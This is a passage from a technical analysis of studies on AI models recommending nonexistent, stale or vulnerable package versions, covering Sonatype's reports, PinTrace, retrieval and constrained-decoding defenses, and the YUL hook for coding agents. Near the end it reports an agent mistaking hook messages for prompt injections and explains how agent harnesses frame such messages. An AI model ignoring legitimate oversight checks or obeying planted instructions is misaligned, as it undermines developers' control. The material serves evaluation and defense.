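That fallback assumes 6 to 20 breaking changes in minor releases, where semantic versioning allows none. Sonatype has not published the hours for each group or the share of upgrades that relied on the fallback.

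Sonatype prices the 314 hours for Latest at $29,516. It assumes 180 dependencies per application, so Latest averages about an hour and 45 minutes per upgrade, compared with a little over an hour for GPT-5's recommendations and 19 minutes for No Breaking Changes.

GPT-5's figure is the least certain because a developer can't adapt code to a version that doesn't exist. Sonatype has not explained whether it used the fallback, which could assign many hours to an invented major release, or treated the release as no change, which would assign none.

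Sonatype estimated the cost for a large company by multiplying the per-application figure for Latest by 1,500 applications, which gave $44.3 million. The per-application figure is a median, but a total requires the mean, so the true total would be higher if a few applications need far more work than the rest. Sonatype also describes No Breaking Changes as "roughly an order of magnitude" cheaper than Latest at this scale, but its chart shows 2,175 weeks of work against 11,775, a factor of 5.4.

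The press release contains a larger error. According to Sonatype, Hybrid costs 2.1 times less than Latest and 2.7 times less than GPT-5's recommendations. Those ratios would make GPT-5's recommendations cost more than Latest, but the report's chart shows them costing less. If Hybrid takes about 150 hours, GPT-5's recommendations, at 192 hours, take only 1.3 times as long.

The 2.7 probably comes from the security results, where Hybrid's gain of 327 percent is 2.7 times GPT-5's 120.4 percent. Somebody seems to have put that ratio into a sentence about cost.

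### sweetalert2, color and color-string

Sonatype names three harmful releases that GPT-5 recommended, all of them JavaScript packages on npm:

- **sweetalert2 11.21.2** displays pop-up messages on websites. This release also shows an anti-war banner to visitors whose browsers are set to Russian when they open a Russian website. Sonatype labels it "data corruption & protestware", but its description mentions only the banner.
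- **color 5.0.1** converts and adjusts colours. Attackers hijacked the package and added code that steals cryptocurrency from wallets in the browser.
- **color-string 2.1.1** reads and writes colour values. The same attackers hijacked it for the same purpose.

Sonatype takes these cases as proof that a model can't detect threats that arise after its training. That is true, but the dates for the two hijacked packages seem odd. The attack took place in September 2025, about eleven months after GPT-5's training cutoff and a month after OpenAI released the model. GPT-5 can't have learned these version numbers in training, and it can't have copied them from the question because Sonatype's last scans were in August.

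GPT-5 probably guessed the version number, though this is an inference that Sonatype does not discuss. If an application used color 5.0.0, the next patch release would be 5.0.1, and a model continuing the pattern would name it. Attackers also have a reason to use the next number, because existing version ranges accept it, so the model and the attackers could both arrive at 5.0.1 by following the usual numbering.

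If that is right, GPT-5 invented the versions in these two recommendations, and Sonatype would have counted them as nonexistent if it had checked them in August 2025. A developer who installed the package during the attack would still have been harmed.

It is less clear how GPT-5 arrived at sweetalert2 version 11.21.2, which came out in the first half of 2025, after the training cutoff but before the scans ended. A company could already have been using that version, so GPT-5 may have repeated the number from the prompt. Or the model may have started from a slightly older release, such as 11.21.0, and guessed a later patch. Sonatype could settle this by publishing the version in use.

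A registry lookup would not have prevented harm from the two hijacks, because it only checks that a version exists. While color 5.0.1 was the newest release, a tool that always chose Latest would have installed it too. Avoiding it required a warning that the release was malicious, or a policy of waiting before installing new releases. These cases support Sonatype's argument for current security data better than the invented versions do, although three examples don't show how often the problem occurs.

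### Upgrades that add vulnerabilities

In the March follow-up, Sonatype describes further cases in which a model recommended a real version with more high-severity vulnerabilities than the one already in use. The packages include vLLM, which runs language models on servers; Transformers, a library for loading and training them; and PySpark, which processes large datasets.

A newer release can have more known flaws than an older one because the code it adds can contain new flaws. This is especially likely in young projects that add features quickly. A model that treats newer versions as safer will usually be right, since most upgrades bring fixes, but it will be wrong about some of these packages.

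As with the Next.js flaw, some of these vulnerabilities may have become public only after the models' training ended. Sonatype has not given the disclosure dates, so its examples don't show which versions were already known to be unsafe when the models were trained.

### Flaws that were public before training ended

Wang and colleagues did compare those dates. They checked the versions in PinTrace against OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities, as it stood in February 2026. When the models wrote versions in code comments, the share of tasks that included at least one version with a known vulnerability ranged from 36.70 percent for Qwen3-30B to 55.70 percent for Kimi-K2.5. For GPT-5.4 it was 46.2 percent.

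The flaws were often serious. Between 63 and 75 percent of the vulnerable versions had a rating of Critical or High.

Depending on the model, 72 to 91 percent of the flaws in the versions it recommended were public before its training cutoff. Without live data, a model can't account for flaws disclosed after its cutoff, but the high share disclosed earlier is strong evidence that missing live data is not the whole cause.

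The conclusion doesn't depend on models' self-reported cutoffs, because the lowest share, 72 percent, is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cutoff Google has published.

Models may recommend unsafe versions because those versions appear often in their training data. A model trained on a warning about requests 2.31.0 can still recommend that version, because far more text uses it than warns against it. The training data may also include few security advisories, so a model may not have been trained on any warning about a flaw, even one that was publicly disclosed.

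These results don't fit Sonatype's statement that models reason soundly and only lack current information. If it were correct, models would mostly avoid versions whose flaws were public long before their training ended. The argument for giving models current vulnerability data is less affected, because having the relevant warning available when they answer could help with old flaws as well as new ones.

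### How much of the exposure comes from the models

The PinTrace results probably overstate how often model-written Python code is vulnerable, because every library in the study had at least one recorded flaw.

The results also include releases that the researchers' software filled in when a model gave no version. These were the latest releases as of February 2026, and some had known vulnerabilities. The most common vulnerable version in the study, django 6.0.1, appears 400 times across all ten models. It almost certainly came from the researchers' software and not from the models, because it came out in January 2026 and one of the ten, GPT-5.4, named no version newer than its August 2025 cutoff.

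GPT-5.4's manifests give a rough idea of the size of this effect, because the software filled in nearly all of their versions. In the manifests, 28.1 percent of tasks included a vulnerable version, compared with 46.2 percent in the comments, where GPT-5.4 chose most versions itself. Its own choices therefore seem to have added about 18 percentage points to an already high rate, though the comparison is inexact because the model wrote different code in the two runs.

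The filled-in versions may also have made the models look less blameworthy, because flaws in a release from early 2026 usually became public after every model's training had ended. Without those versions, the share of flaws disclosed before the cutoff would probably be higher than 72 to 91 percent.

A safe version also has to work with the code. After their installation test, Wang and colleagues ran a type checker, a program that looks for mismatches between the code and the libraries it uses. With versions in comments, only 36.9 percent of GPT-5.4's tasks both passed this check and had no version with a known vulnerability. For the other models, the share ranged from 12.1 to 32.1 percent.

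Replacing a vulnerable version may be difficult too. Of 1,289 vulnerable versions in the study, only 63 had a release in the same major series with no known flaws. For the other 95 percent, a developer who wanted such a release would have to move to another major version and risk breaking changes.

That share is surprisingly high. Maintainers often fix flaws in patch releases, as deepdiff's did. A new release can fix one flaw and still have another, but it would be worth checking how the researchers matched flaws to versions before relying on the figure. Even if the figure is right, a patch release that removes the most dangerous of five flaws is a useful upgrade. Sonatype's score counts such partial improvements, which may be one reason No Breaking Changes scores so well.

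### Sonatype's yardstick

Sonatype's strategies have an advantage in this comparison because the company uses its own data both to choose versions and to judge them. Hybrid checks whether a version has a security score of 100, and Sonatype then uses the same score to measure Hybrid's performance, so a high result is partly built in. If Sonatype's database misses a flaw or rates it too low, the error will affect both the strategy and the evaluation.

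The strategies also benefit from hindsight, because in the March study Sonatype used data from February 2026 both to choose versions and to measure their vulnerabilities. In real use, a team chooses a version today and researchers find flaws in it later. A fairer test would fix every strategy's choices on one date and score them six months later with an independent database such as OSV. Sonatype's strategies would probably still beat a model relying on its training data, but by a smaller margin.

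Sonatype also measured how often a model picked exactly the same version as one of Sonatype's own strategies. The models matched only 6 to 10 percent of the time, which Sonatype treats as a sign of poor choices. But a package can have several releases with no known flaws, and this measure counts a different safe release as a mismatch.

The follow-up also reports much smaller security gains for models than the January study did. The best model gained at most 68 percent on Maven Central, about 40 percent on npm and 28 percent on PyPI, while Hybrid gained 309, 305 and 269 percent respectively. Sonatype concludes that newer models improve security less than GPT-5 did in January because they more often recommend no change.

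This comparison has a serious problem, because GPT-5 was also one of the seven models in the follow-up. If the best model on each registry gained 68 percent or less, GPT-5's gain fell from an average of 120.4 percent in January to at most 68 percent on each of the three registries, unless Sonatype left it out of this part of the analysis. The model had not changed, so the cause must be the new vulnerability data, the different set of components or some other change in method, rather than caution in newer models.

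### Two counts of the remaining vulnerabilities

Sonatype also counted the Critical and High vulnerabilities that would remain if a team followed all of a model's recommendations. It published two conflicting sets of figures for the same components, which number about 37,000.

| | First count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest remaining | About 4,100 | 10,830 |
| Most remaining | About 5,300 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 14,325 (Claude Sonnet 3.7) |
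| Remaining with Sonatype's Hybrid | Not given | About 4,430 |

The last figure comes from subtraction. In the second count, Hybrid removes about 6,400 vulnerabilities from the best model's total and about 9,900 from the worst's, leaving roughly 4,430 in each case. Claude Opus 4.6 leaves fewer than that on its own in the first count. Sonatype must have counted vulnerabilities differently in the two charts, because otherwise a model working from memory would outperform its best strategy.

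Sonatype does not explain the difference. The first count may include each component once, while the second includes it once for every application that uses it. The totals differ by a factor of about 2.6 to 2.7 for the best and worst results, which would fit this explanation or any other rule that raises all the models' totals by about the same proportion. Comparisons within one count may still be sound, but the absolute numbers are not reliable until Sonatype says what they measure.

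In the second count, GPT-5 left the fewest vulnerabilities in place. It left fewer serious flaws than newer models that invented far fewer versions, so a low rate of invented versions is a poor guide to security.

The follow-up also gives conflicting figures for how many of the remaining flaws developers could fix. According to its summary, safe upgrades without breaking changes could fix 60 to 70 percent, another 20 percent need an engineering decision, and about 10 percent have no safe upgrade. The main text gives the same 60 to 70 percent for Hybrid, which can choose versions with breaking changes, and says developers cannot fix the flaws Hybrid leaves, which would be 30 to 40 percent.

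Sonatype's competitor Endor Labs gives a very different estimate. According to its *Introducing AURI Fix for Open Source*, upgrades can safely fix only 10 percent of open source vulnerabilities in company code, while changes to a company's own code can mitigate 82 percent. Both companies were promoting products, Sonatype's for choosing upgrades and Endor Labs' for fixing vulnerabilities, and each company's estimate favours its own approach. They may also define a safe fix differently.

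### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

In November 2026 the software security company CleanStart (2026) published a report on trust in software dependencies. *Study warns AI software recommendations hide growing risk* (Mitchell, 2026) cites the report's figure that only 20 percent of AI-generated dependency recommendations were both valid and free of known vulnerabilities. CleanStart compiled the report from other organisations' audits, surveys and research, so the figure is not a new measurement that confirms Sonatype's findings.

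CleanStart's figure for safe versions almost certainly comes from Endor Labs, whose figure has the same definition and value. In Endor Labs' *State of Dependency Management 2025*, Plate and Compagna (2025) found that one in five versions recommended by AI coding assistants was safe to use. They also reported that 34 percent of versions did not exist and 49 percent had known vulnerabilities, which would leave 17 percent safe. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* gives the vulnerable share as 44 to 49 percent, depending on the model, and defines a safe version as one that is neither hallucinated nor vulnerable.

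Plate and Compagna tested Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, using three models. According to Resilient Cyber, the rate of hallucinated dependencies ranged from 15.5 to 33.7 percent, so the 34 percent in the summary is the worst result, not an average. The 20 percent safe share applies to Cursor without security tools, and it rose to 57 percent when the researchers connected them.

Other parts of CleanStart's report also seem to repeat earlier work. Its results for 947 audited commercial codebases very probably come from Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), an annual report on such audits. Its claim that live registry data reduces high-risk and critical recommendations by roughly 70 percent closely matches Sonatype's March result. If Sonatype is the source, citing CleanStart in support of Sonatype would count the same evidence twice.

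The 20 percent figure is therefore a 2025 result from one coding tool, and Endor Labs, like Sonatype, sells products that address the problem it measured. PinTrace allows an independent comparison. For the five models that gave versions in code comments for at least 88 percent of libraries, the published rates imply that about 48 to 54 percent of versions were both real and free of known flaws. That is more than twice Endor Labs' figure, even though PinTrace included only libraries with a history of vulnerabilities. PinTrace tested newer models and covered only Python, while Endor Labs also tested JavaScript, Java and .NET packages.

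## Whether live data removes the error

Sonatype attributes both the invented and the unsafe versions to the models' lack of current data. In the press release for the March 2026 study, Brian Fox of Sonatype calls dependency management "a data problem" and not just a reasoning problem. If he is right, a cheap model with a good data source should choose versions better than an expensive model without one. Sonatype tested this in a small experiment.

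### The argument for data over size

Sonatype's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A good choice of version depends on facts that change daily, such as which releases exist and which have known flaws.
2. A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, do not contain those facts.
3. The remedy is therefore better data and not a larger model.

The argument for live data is strongest for versions released after a model was trained. The four registries gained roughly 50,000 versions a day in 2025, and a larger model or better reasoning can't recover the ones it wasn't trained on. Looking them up in the registry takes moments and costs far less than training a new model.

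Like Sonatype, Wang and colleagues recommend connecting models to a live source of vulnerability data, because a model's training data can't include flaws disclosed after it was collected.

Live data would prevent the errors behind Sonatype's 27.76 percent figure, but a model could also avoid them without it. Registries constantly add releases and rarely remove them, so a model could name only old releases that it recalls reliably. It would need daily data to find the newest or safest release, but that is a harder task than passing Sonatype's registry check.

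The weights also contain more about versions than the argument suggests. The best model in the March study invented versions in about 6 percent of answers without looking anything up. Greater caution probably explains only part of that improvement. Most of the flaws in the versions that PinTrace's models chose were public before training ended. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to connect a version number with its flaws when they write it. The researchers suggest marking vulnerable versions in the training data, or giving them less weight, but did not test either idea.

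Training more facts into a model's weights can weaken its other abilities. Liu and colleagues compared a small programming model, DeepSeek-Coder, with a copy that other researchers had trained further on answers without invented package names. The extra training cut the share of invented names from 16.1 to 2.7 percent, but it also lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a test of programming ability, from 72.6 to 45.7 percent.

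The two premises therefore support a weaker conclusion than Sonatype's. No model of any size can reliably choose current versions from memory, but a larger model might still make better use of live data.

### GPT-5 Nano with and without Guide

Sonatype ran its experiment with GPT-5 Nano, which it describes as OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. It gave the model one tool, the version recommendation service of its own product, Guide. For each package, the service returns a ranked list of possible upgrades with their known vulnerabilities, licence information and signs of breaking changes. Tool use was optional, and the model had up to three turns per component. Sonatype collected Guide's responses beforehand so it could repeat the test with the same data.

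The test covered 397 components, which Sonatype selected from the full set of about 37,000 because they were difficult. The counts in the table are the published rates multiplied by 397.

| Model | Source of live data | Nonexistent versions | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | None | 88.9 percent | 353 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 35.8 percent | 142 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 32.0 percent | 127 |
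| GPT-5 Nano | Sonatype Guide | 6.8 percent | 27 |

The chart in the PDF edition of Sonatype's study labels the Claude model Opus 4.5, but the text and the rest of the study list it as Opus 4.6.

GPT-5 Nano, a small model, invented about 326 fewer versions with Guide. Its recommendations also left 19 fewer Critical and 38 fewer High vulnerabilities than those of Opus 4.6. Sonatype gives no totals for this sample, so it is unclear how large these differences are in proportion. As in its other comparisons, Sonatype used the same data to rank the versions and to judge them.

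The 88.9 percent figure is a poor guide to how GPT-5 Nano performs on ordinary packages. Sonatype built the sample from three overlapping groups: about 220 components for which GPT-5 Nano had already invented a version, about 160 with a Critical or High vulnerability, and about 160 for which several large models had invented versions. It then removed duplicates and adjusted the balance between registries.

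Testing a model on questions because it got them wrong before raises its measured error rate. Suppose a model invents a version for half of all packages. If a test contains only its earlier failures, its error rate will be close to 100 percent, even though the model is no worse. In Sonatype's sample, the 220 earlier failures alone could account for 55 percentage points of the 88.9 percent error rate.

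The 220 components can't account for all of the invented versions. Even if GPT-5 Nano failed on all 220 again, it must also have invented versions for about 133 of the other 177 components, or 75 percent. Those components were hard too, and Sonatype has not published the model's error rate for the full set, so how much Guide helps with an ordinary package is unknown.

The models' results on these components might also have improved slightly without any tool, because a model that invents a version once may give a real one when asked again. Sonatype has not said whether the 88.9 percent comes from a new run or from the answers it used to choose the sample. But chance could hardly explain a fall to 6.8 percent.

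The sample also makes the large models look worse than usual, because it includes components on which several of them had failed. Opus 4.6 invented versions for 32 percent of these components, while the best large model did so for about 6 percent of the full set. GPT-5 Nano with Guide had a similar rate, 6.8 percent, but the two rates come from different samples, and it would probably do better on ordinary packages.

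### The comparisons Sonatype left out

GPT-5 Nano had Guide and Opus 4.6 did not, so comparing them varies both the model and the data. To show that size doesn't matter once a model has good data, Sonatype would need to give Opus 4.6 the same tool. If both models then had an error rate of about 7 percent, the claim would hold for this task. If Opus 4.6 made no errors, the larger model would still have an advantage. Without a tool, there was a gap of 57 percentage points between the two models, although the choice of sample exaggerates it.

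Many customers would also use Guide with a large model. According to InfoQ (2026), Guide supplies data to coding tools such as Copilot, Claude and Codex. Guide's AWS listing advertises a 155 percent security improvement over "a leading AI coding assistant" but does not name the assistant or the test.

Sonatype also didn't test a free registry lookup, which npm, PyPI, Maven Central and NuGet all offer. A tool that returned only a package's published versions might have prevented most of the invented ones, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement depended on Sonatype's own data. Sonatype sells Guide, and prospective customers need a comparison with a free lookup to judge what it adds.

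The cost comparison is incomplete as well. Sonatype calculates that GPT-5 Nano is 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, at $0.14 against $10 per million tokens. That ratio leaves out the price of Guide. It also compares prices per token rather than per answer, although the tool's responses use tokens and GPT-5 Nano may need several turns. However, Sonatype also left out the hidden tokens that large models use for reasoning, which would make those models more expensive.

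### Instructions compared with supplied versions

Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of data from that of the model, because they gave all ten models in PinTrace the same information. They first told the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities. In another run, they instead supplied a specific version for each library the task was expected to need.

They chose these versions by a fixed rule, using PyPI's release records and the public vulnerability database OSV. The rule selected each library's newest release without a known flaw. For the 8.67 percent of libraries with no such release, it selected the release with the fewest known flaws.

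This experiment measured vulnerabilities and whether the code worked, but not whether the recommended versions existed. The researchers tested the code with BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks that come with tests. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Vulnerable versions: no help | With instruction | With supplied versions | Programs passing tests: no help | With instruction | With supplied versions |
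|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5% | 38.4% | 10.0% | 48.6% | 46.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.6% | 46.6% | 12.0% | 7.3% | 23.6% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 42.8% | 12.8% | 18.2% | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 36.4% | 15.6% | 6.9% | 7.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.9% | 32.2% | 22.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 41.1% |

The instruction barely improved security. It lowered the share of vulnerable versions by at most 2.1 percentage points in any of the ten models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the share rose by 8 points. It helped several models write working code, perhaps because they chose newer releases that still install on a current version of Python.

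Supplying versions helped much more. The share of vulnerable versions fell for every model, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and nine of the ten models passed far more tests. GPT-5.4's pass rate was already high and fell slightly.

The pass rates with supplied versions are consistent with a total of 630 tasks, while those for the other two conditions are consistent with 724, so the runs may not have covered the same programs. This difference can't explain the improvement, because even if Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed the other 94 tasks, its pass rate would still have risen from 7 to about 40 percent.

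These results support Sonatype's view that data matter a great deal, but they show that the model matters too. With the same supplied versions, GPT-5.4's share of vulnerable versions was less than half of Qwen3-30B's. In a closer comparison, between the two Qwen3 models, the larger ended with 15.6 percent vulnerable versions and the smaller with 22.2 percent, although the smaller had started with a lower share. Their test results were nearly equal, so the advantage of size depended on the measure used.

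Even GPT-5.4 stayed above the 8.67 percent that Wang and colleagues treat as the lowest possible result. They conclude that the models added libraries for which they had been given no version, and chose vulnerable releases of some. That is plausible, but the true minimum may be higher. If the 8.67 percent counts each library once, a popular library with no safe release would add more to the models' results than to this figure.

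More data didn't always help. In a further run, the researchers added descriptions of up to 20 functions from each library, chosen by matching words in the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass rate fell from 45.9 to 41.9 percent, and no model gained more than about 2 points. The question describes what a program should do, so the search often found functions that the program didn't need.

### Why a list of real versions doesn't prevent every error

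GPT-5 Nano still recommended about 27 versions that do not exist when it could use Guide. Sonatype has not explained these cases. Under its setup, the model could have answered from memory without using Guide, called Guide without using the result, or copied a version number incorrectly. Guide may also have had no suitable upgrade for some packages, leaving the model to guess.

All of these are possible because the tool only advises the model. Studies of package names show how much the results of such advice can vary. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire and colleagues tested eight small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. One of their methods was retrieval, in which a program searches a package list for entries related to the question and adds them to the prompt, in this case five per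 question.

Retrieval reduced the average share of invented names from 29.7 to 18.1 percent, but the average hides a failure in one language.

| Language | Average change with retrieval | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 10.7 points lower | 8 of 8 |
| Ruby | 23.4 points lower | 8 of 8 |
| Rust | 24.9 points lower | 7 of 8 |
| JavaScript | 12.7 points higher | 1 of 8 |

In JavaScript, the smallest Gemma model's rate of invented names rose from 33.7 to 60.9 percent when it was given registry data. Djire and colleagues suspect that the npm package list or the way their program searched it caused the increase. Giving a model data from a registry can make its answers worse if the search works badly.

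According to the paper's abstract, retrieval lowered the error rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but the detailed results show reductions in 24. In 19 of those 24, retrieval had the lowest error rate of all the methods tested.

The same study also shows that invented names have causes other than missing data. Models normally choose each word partly at random from the likely options. When the researchers made them always choose the most likely word, without giving them any new information, the average share of invented names fell from 29.7 to 25.6 percent.

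Retrieval gave weaker protection when the prompt itself contained an error. When the researchers asked models to install packages that did not exist, the share of invented names with retrieval ranged from 11.4 to 87.2 percent. Similarly, if a manifest already contains an invented version number from an earlier answer, a model may well accept it as real, though none of these studies tested that.

### Zero errors by construction

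In January, Sonatype reported "zero AI hallucinations" for its own system on the same 36,870 components. In a March blog post, it said that with live data, hallucinations "disappeared across the entire dataset". The zero result is for Sonatype's upgrade strategies, which select from existing releases. Neither statement describes GPT-5 Nano with Guide, which still had an error rate of 6.8 percent on the hard components.

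A system that can choose only from a list of published versions will never recommend one that doesn't exist. A program that always picked the oldest release, or picked at random, would also score zero for nonexistent versions. The result confirms that Sonatype's system works as designed, but it doesn't show that it chooses well.

The same guarantee is possible with a language model if software restricts what it can write. Liu and colleagues did this for package names with PackMonitor. A model writes one token at a time. When it begins a package name after "pip install", PackMonitor blocks every token that can't lead to a name on a list of 706,618 names from PyPI. It lets the model end the name only when it matches one on the list.

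PackMonitor reduced the share of invented package names from between 3.3 and 8.4 percent to zero for all five models in the study. Retrieval lowered the share only slightly for four models and raised it slightly for the fifth. PackMonitor made responses 7 to 28 percent slower on average but did not change the models' HumanEval scores. A model can still write an invented name in a requirements.txt file or in ordinary text, because PackMonitor does not affect those parts of an answer.

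A package name that exists can still be the wrong one. In one of the paper's examples, a model suggests google-protobuf when the correct package is protobuf. Once the model has written "google-p", PackMonitor lets it continue only to a real name that starts that way. It could end up with google-pasta, a package for restructuring Python code, and this would count as a success. PackMonitor would also accept a malicious package if an attacker had registered it before the list was made.

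The method should suit version numbers well, although Liu and colleagues didn't test them. PyPI has hundreds of thousands of package names, but a single package usually has far fewer versions. For opencv-python, the software would force a model that had generated 4.8.0 to continue to a real release such as 4.8.0.76. A developer could get the same result without controlling individual tokens by asking the model to choose from a numbered list of real releases and rejecting any other answer.

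### The data needed for existence and for safety

Checking whether a version exists requires only the registry's list of releases for that package. A free lookup would therefore be enough to prevent the 27.76 percent of recommendations that name nonexistent versions, provided that the system rejects every version not on the list.

Judging whether a version is safe takes much more than confirming that it exists. A vulnerability record has to identify the affected releases, and some records give only the first affected version and the one with the fix. Wang and colleagues had to combine these ranges with PyPI's full release history before they could look up a version. Vulnerability records also change after a release comes out, and checking for malware may require a separate source. A safe release also may not work with the project's code.

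Sonatype's data on vulnerabilities, malware and breaking changes could help with this harder task. But the large reductions in PinTrace came from OSV and PyPI, which are free. The case for paying for Sonatype's data depends on how much better its recommendations are than those a developer could get from these public sources, and Sonatype's experiment did not measure that.

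## What coding agents do when they can look versions up

Unlike GPT-5 in Sonatype's January test, a coding agent can run a package manager, which fetches a real release from the registry. The 27.76 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents in late 2026 put invented versions into manifests. Nobody appears to have counted that directly. The closest measurement, from autumn 2026, counted stale versions. It showed that agents still write many version numbers from memory, especially where no install command exists.

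### Commands that choose the version

An agent that needs the Fastify package can type a version number into package.json, and that number may come from the model's memory. It can also run `npm install fastify`, which requires only the package's name. According to npm, this command normally installs the release tagged "latest" in the registry. If that release doesn't work with the installed version of Node.js, the program that runs the code, npm picks the newest one that does.

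Other languages have similar commands. Astral's *Managing dependencies*, part of the manual for the Python package manager uv, explains that `uv add httpx` finds the most recent compatible version and writes it into the manifest as a minimum, such as `httpx>=0.27.2`. According to Rust's *cargo-add*, `cargo add regex` uses the latest release in the registry unless the project already has the package from another source.

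These commands can't record an invented version if the model leaves the version number out. If it gives an exact version that doesn't exist, the installation fails. In an example from the uv manual, the error message also gives the highest release available. An agent can read that message and correct itself immediately, so the mistake does much less harm than it would in an answer that a developer copies by hand.

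An agent that types a version range can still base it on a version that doesn't exist. If the agent raises ^7.0.0 to ^7.1.0 and the installed version already satisfies the new range, npm keeps that version and updates only the range recorded in the lockfile. The agent would see no error even if 7.1.0 had never existed.

### Sixty tasks in six ecosystems

In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested two coding agents on 60 small programming tasks, one for each of the ten most downloaded packages in six ecosystems: npm, PyPI, Maven, Go, Rust's Cargo, and GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests projects with reusable steps called actions. Each task asked for a feature that the package could provide, without mentioning a package or a manifest. One Python task asked for a project that does heavy array and matrix computations, for which an agent might choose numpy.

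Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times. In some runs the agent never declared the expected package, which left 146 usable runs for Opus and 139 for DeepSeek. The researchers counted a run as stale if the agent's declaration would not fetch the package's latest release as of 2 October 2026.

| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Claude Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
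|---|---|---|
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29 percent) | 54 of 139 (39 percent) |
| All except GitHub Actions | 12 of 116 (10 percent) | 24 of 109 (22 percent) |

The 29 and 39 percent measure stale versions, not nonexistent ones, so they can't be compared with Sonatype's 27.76 percent. Every stale version that Sharma and colleagues give as an example is real. An invented exact version would also count as stale under their definition, because it wouldn't fetch the latest release. Outside GitHub Actions, Opus therefore declared an invented exact version of the expected package in at most 12 of 116 runs, and probably in far fewer. This limit doesn't cover other packages in the same run, or ranges with an invented minimum.

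The tasks were also easier than Sonatype's in one respect, because they involved only very popular packages. An agent relying on memory might do worse with an obscure package, but an install command works equally well for popular and obscure packages.

GitHub Actions accounts for most of the stale runs. It has no install command, so both agents wrote version labels from memory, such as actions/checkout@v4 when the latest release was v7.0.1. The v4 label exists and the workflow can run, but it stays on version 4.

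Most of the remaining difference between the agents comes from Maven. Excluding Maven and GitHub Actions, Opus used stale versions in 6 of 86 runs (7 percent) and DeepSeek in 5 of 79 (6 percent). Opus read Maven Central's list of releases before writing the manifest in 24 of its 30 Maven runs. DeepSeek queried Maven Central in only 14, mostly for the version of the Spring Boot framework, and wrote the versions of other libraries from memory. In all three runs of one task it wrote junit-jupiter 5.11.4, although 6.1.3 was available. The two models ran in different programs, so the study can't show whether the model or the program made Opus look versions up more often.

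The npm result is based on only 17 runs, because the agents used the expected package in only about three of the ten tasks. If the true stale rate were 10 percent and the runs were independent, there would still be about a 17 percent chance of finding no stale versions in 17 runs. For PyPI, with 44 runs, the chance would be about 1 percent.

Looking a version up didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a Maven Central search service whose outdated index listed Spring Boot 3.5.3 as the newest release. In another run, DeepSeek found that the latest version of mysql-connector-j, a database connector, was 26.7.0, the first release under a new numbering scheme, but it chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

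Some old versions were sensible choices. Both agents used version 0.24 of the Go package golang.org/x/tools because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. Each agent had one stale Go run per round of ten tasks, so this package could account for all six stale Go runs. In another task, a Kotlin project had to run on Java 7, and both agents usually chose an old Kotlin release that still supported Java 7.

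### Blocking a stale version before it reaches the manifest

YUL is a program that Sharma and colleagues built to stop agents from using stale versions. It relies on a hook, a command that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's loop, whatever the model decides to do. The check works as follows:

1. The agent tries to edit a manifest, or to run an install command that includes a version.
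2. YUL intercepts the action before the file changes or the command runs.
3. YUL looks up the latest release of each package in the registry.
4. If an exact version is out of date, a range excludes the latest release or a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the action.
5. YUL sends the agent a message with the version to use. For a nonexistent package it has no version to suggest, so it asks for a real package instead.
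6. The agent tries again, and YUL repeats the check.

Suppose an agent writes a requirements.txt with numpy 1.26.4, pandas below version 3, and a package called numpyfast. YUL blocks the whole edit and returns a message with suggested replacements for the first two, numpy 2.5.4 and a pandas range that starts at 3.0.6. The message also includes a request to replace numpyfast, which isn't on PyPI.

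Sharma and colleagues then ran all the tasks again with YUL installed. Opus first tried a stale version in 42 of 144 usable runs and ended on the latest release in 39 of them, or 93 percent. DeepSeek did so in 54 of 148 and ended on the latest release in 52, or 96 percent. (The 42 and 54 match the earlier counts by coincidence.)

The paper describes YUL as guaranteeing that no stale dependency is written, but YUL can only check declarations it can read. In two of its three uncorrected runs, Opus put a stale range in a part of the Cargo manifest that YUL doesn't parse. In the third, a compatibility requirement kept Opus on an older release.

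DeepSeek failed twice because it mistook YUL's suggestions, which named versions released after its training, for prompt injections (text that an attacker plants to give a model instructions). It flagged a possible injection in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs and 2 Maven runs. It wrote that version 2.5.252 of the database H2 "doesn't sound real". In some runs it checked the suggestion against GitHub's official tags and accepted it, but in one it claimed that "v7 doesn't exist".

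DeepSeek treated real versions as nonexistent, whereas GPT-5 recommended nonexistent versions in Sonatype's test. Both errors can come from relying on training data that ends too early. Rejecting real versions might also explain some of the nonexistent ones that GPT-5 Nano gave when it had access to Sonatype Guide.

Opus accepted the same kind of suggestion without suspicion. Claude Code labels the message as hook feedback, which its built-in instructions tell the model to treat as coming from the user. OpenCode passes the message on as an error from the file-writing tool, without naming YUL. Sharma and colleagues attribute the models' different reactions to this difference in presentation, which is plausible, but they didn't try DeepSeek in Claude Code. Either way, a developer who adds a version check to an agent should make clear where the check's messages come from and let the agent confirm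 a version in the registry.

The study recorded which version each run ended on but didn't test whether the finished program worked. This matters where agents deliberately chose old versions, because upgrading to the latest release could break the project or require a newer version of its programming language.

### Written instructions

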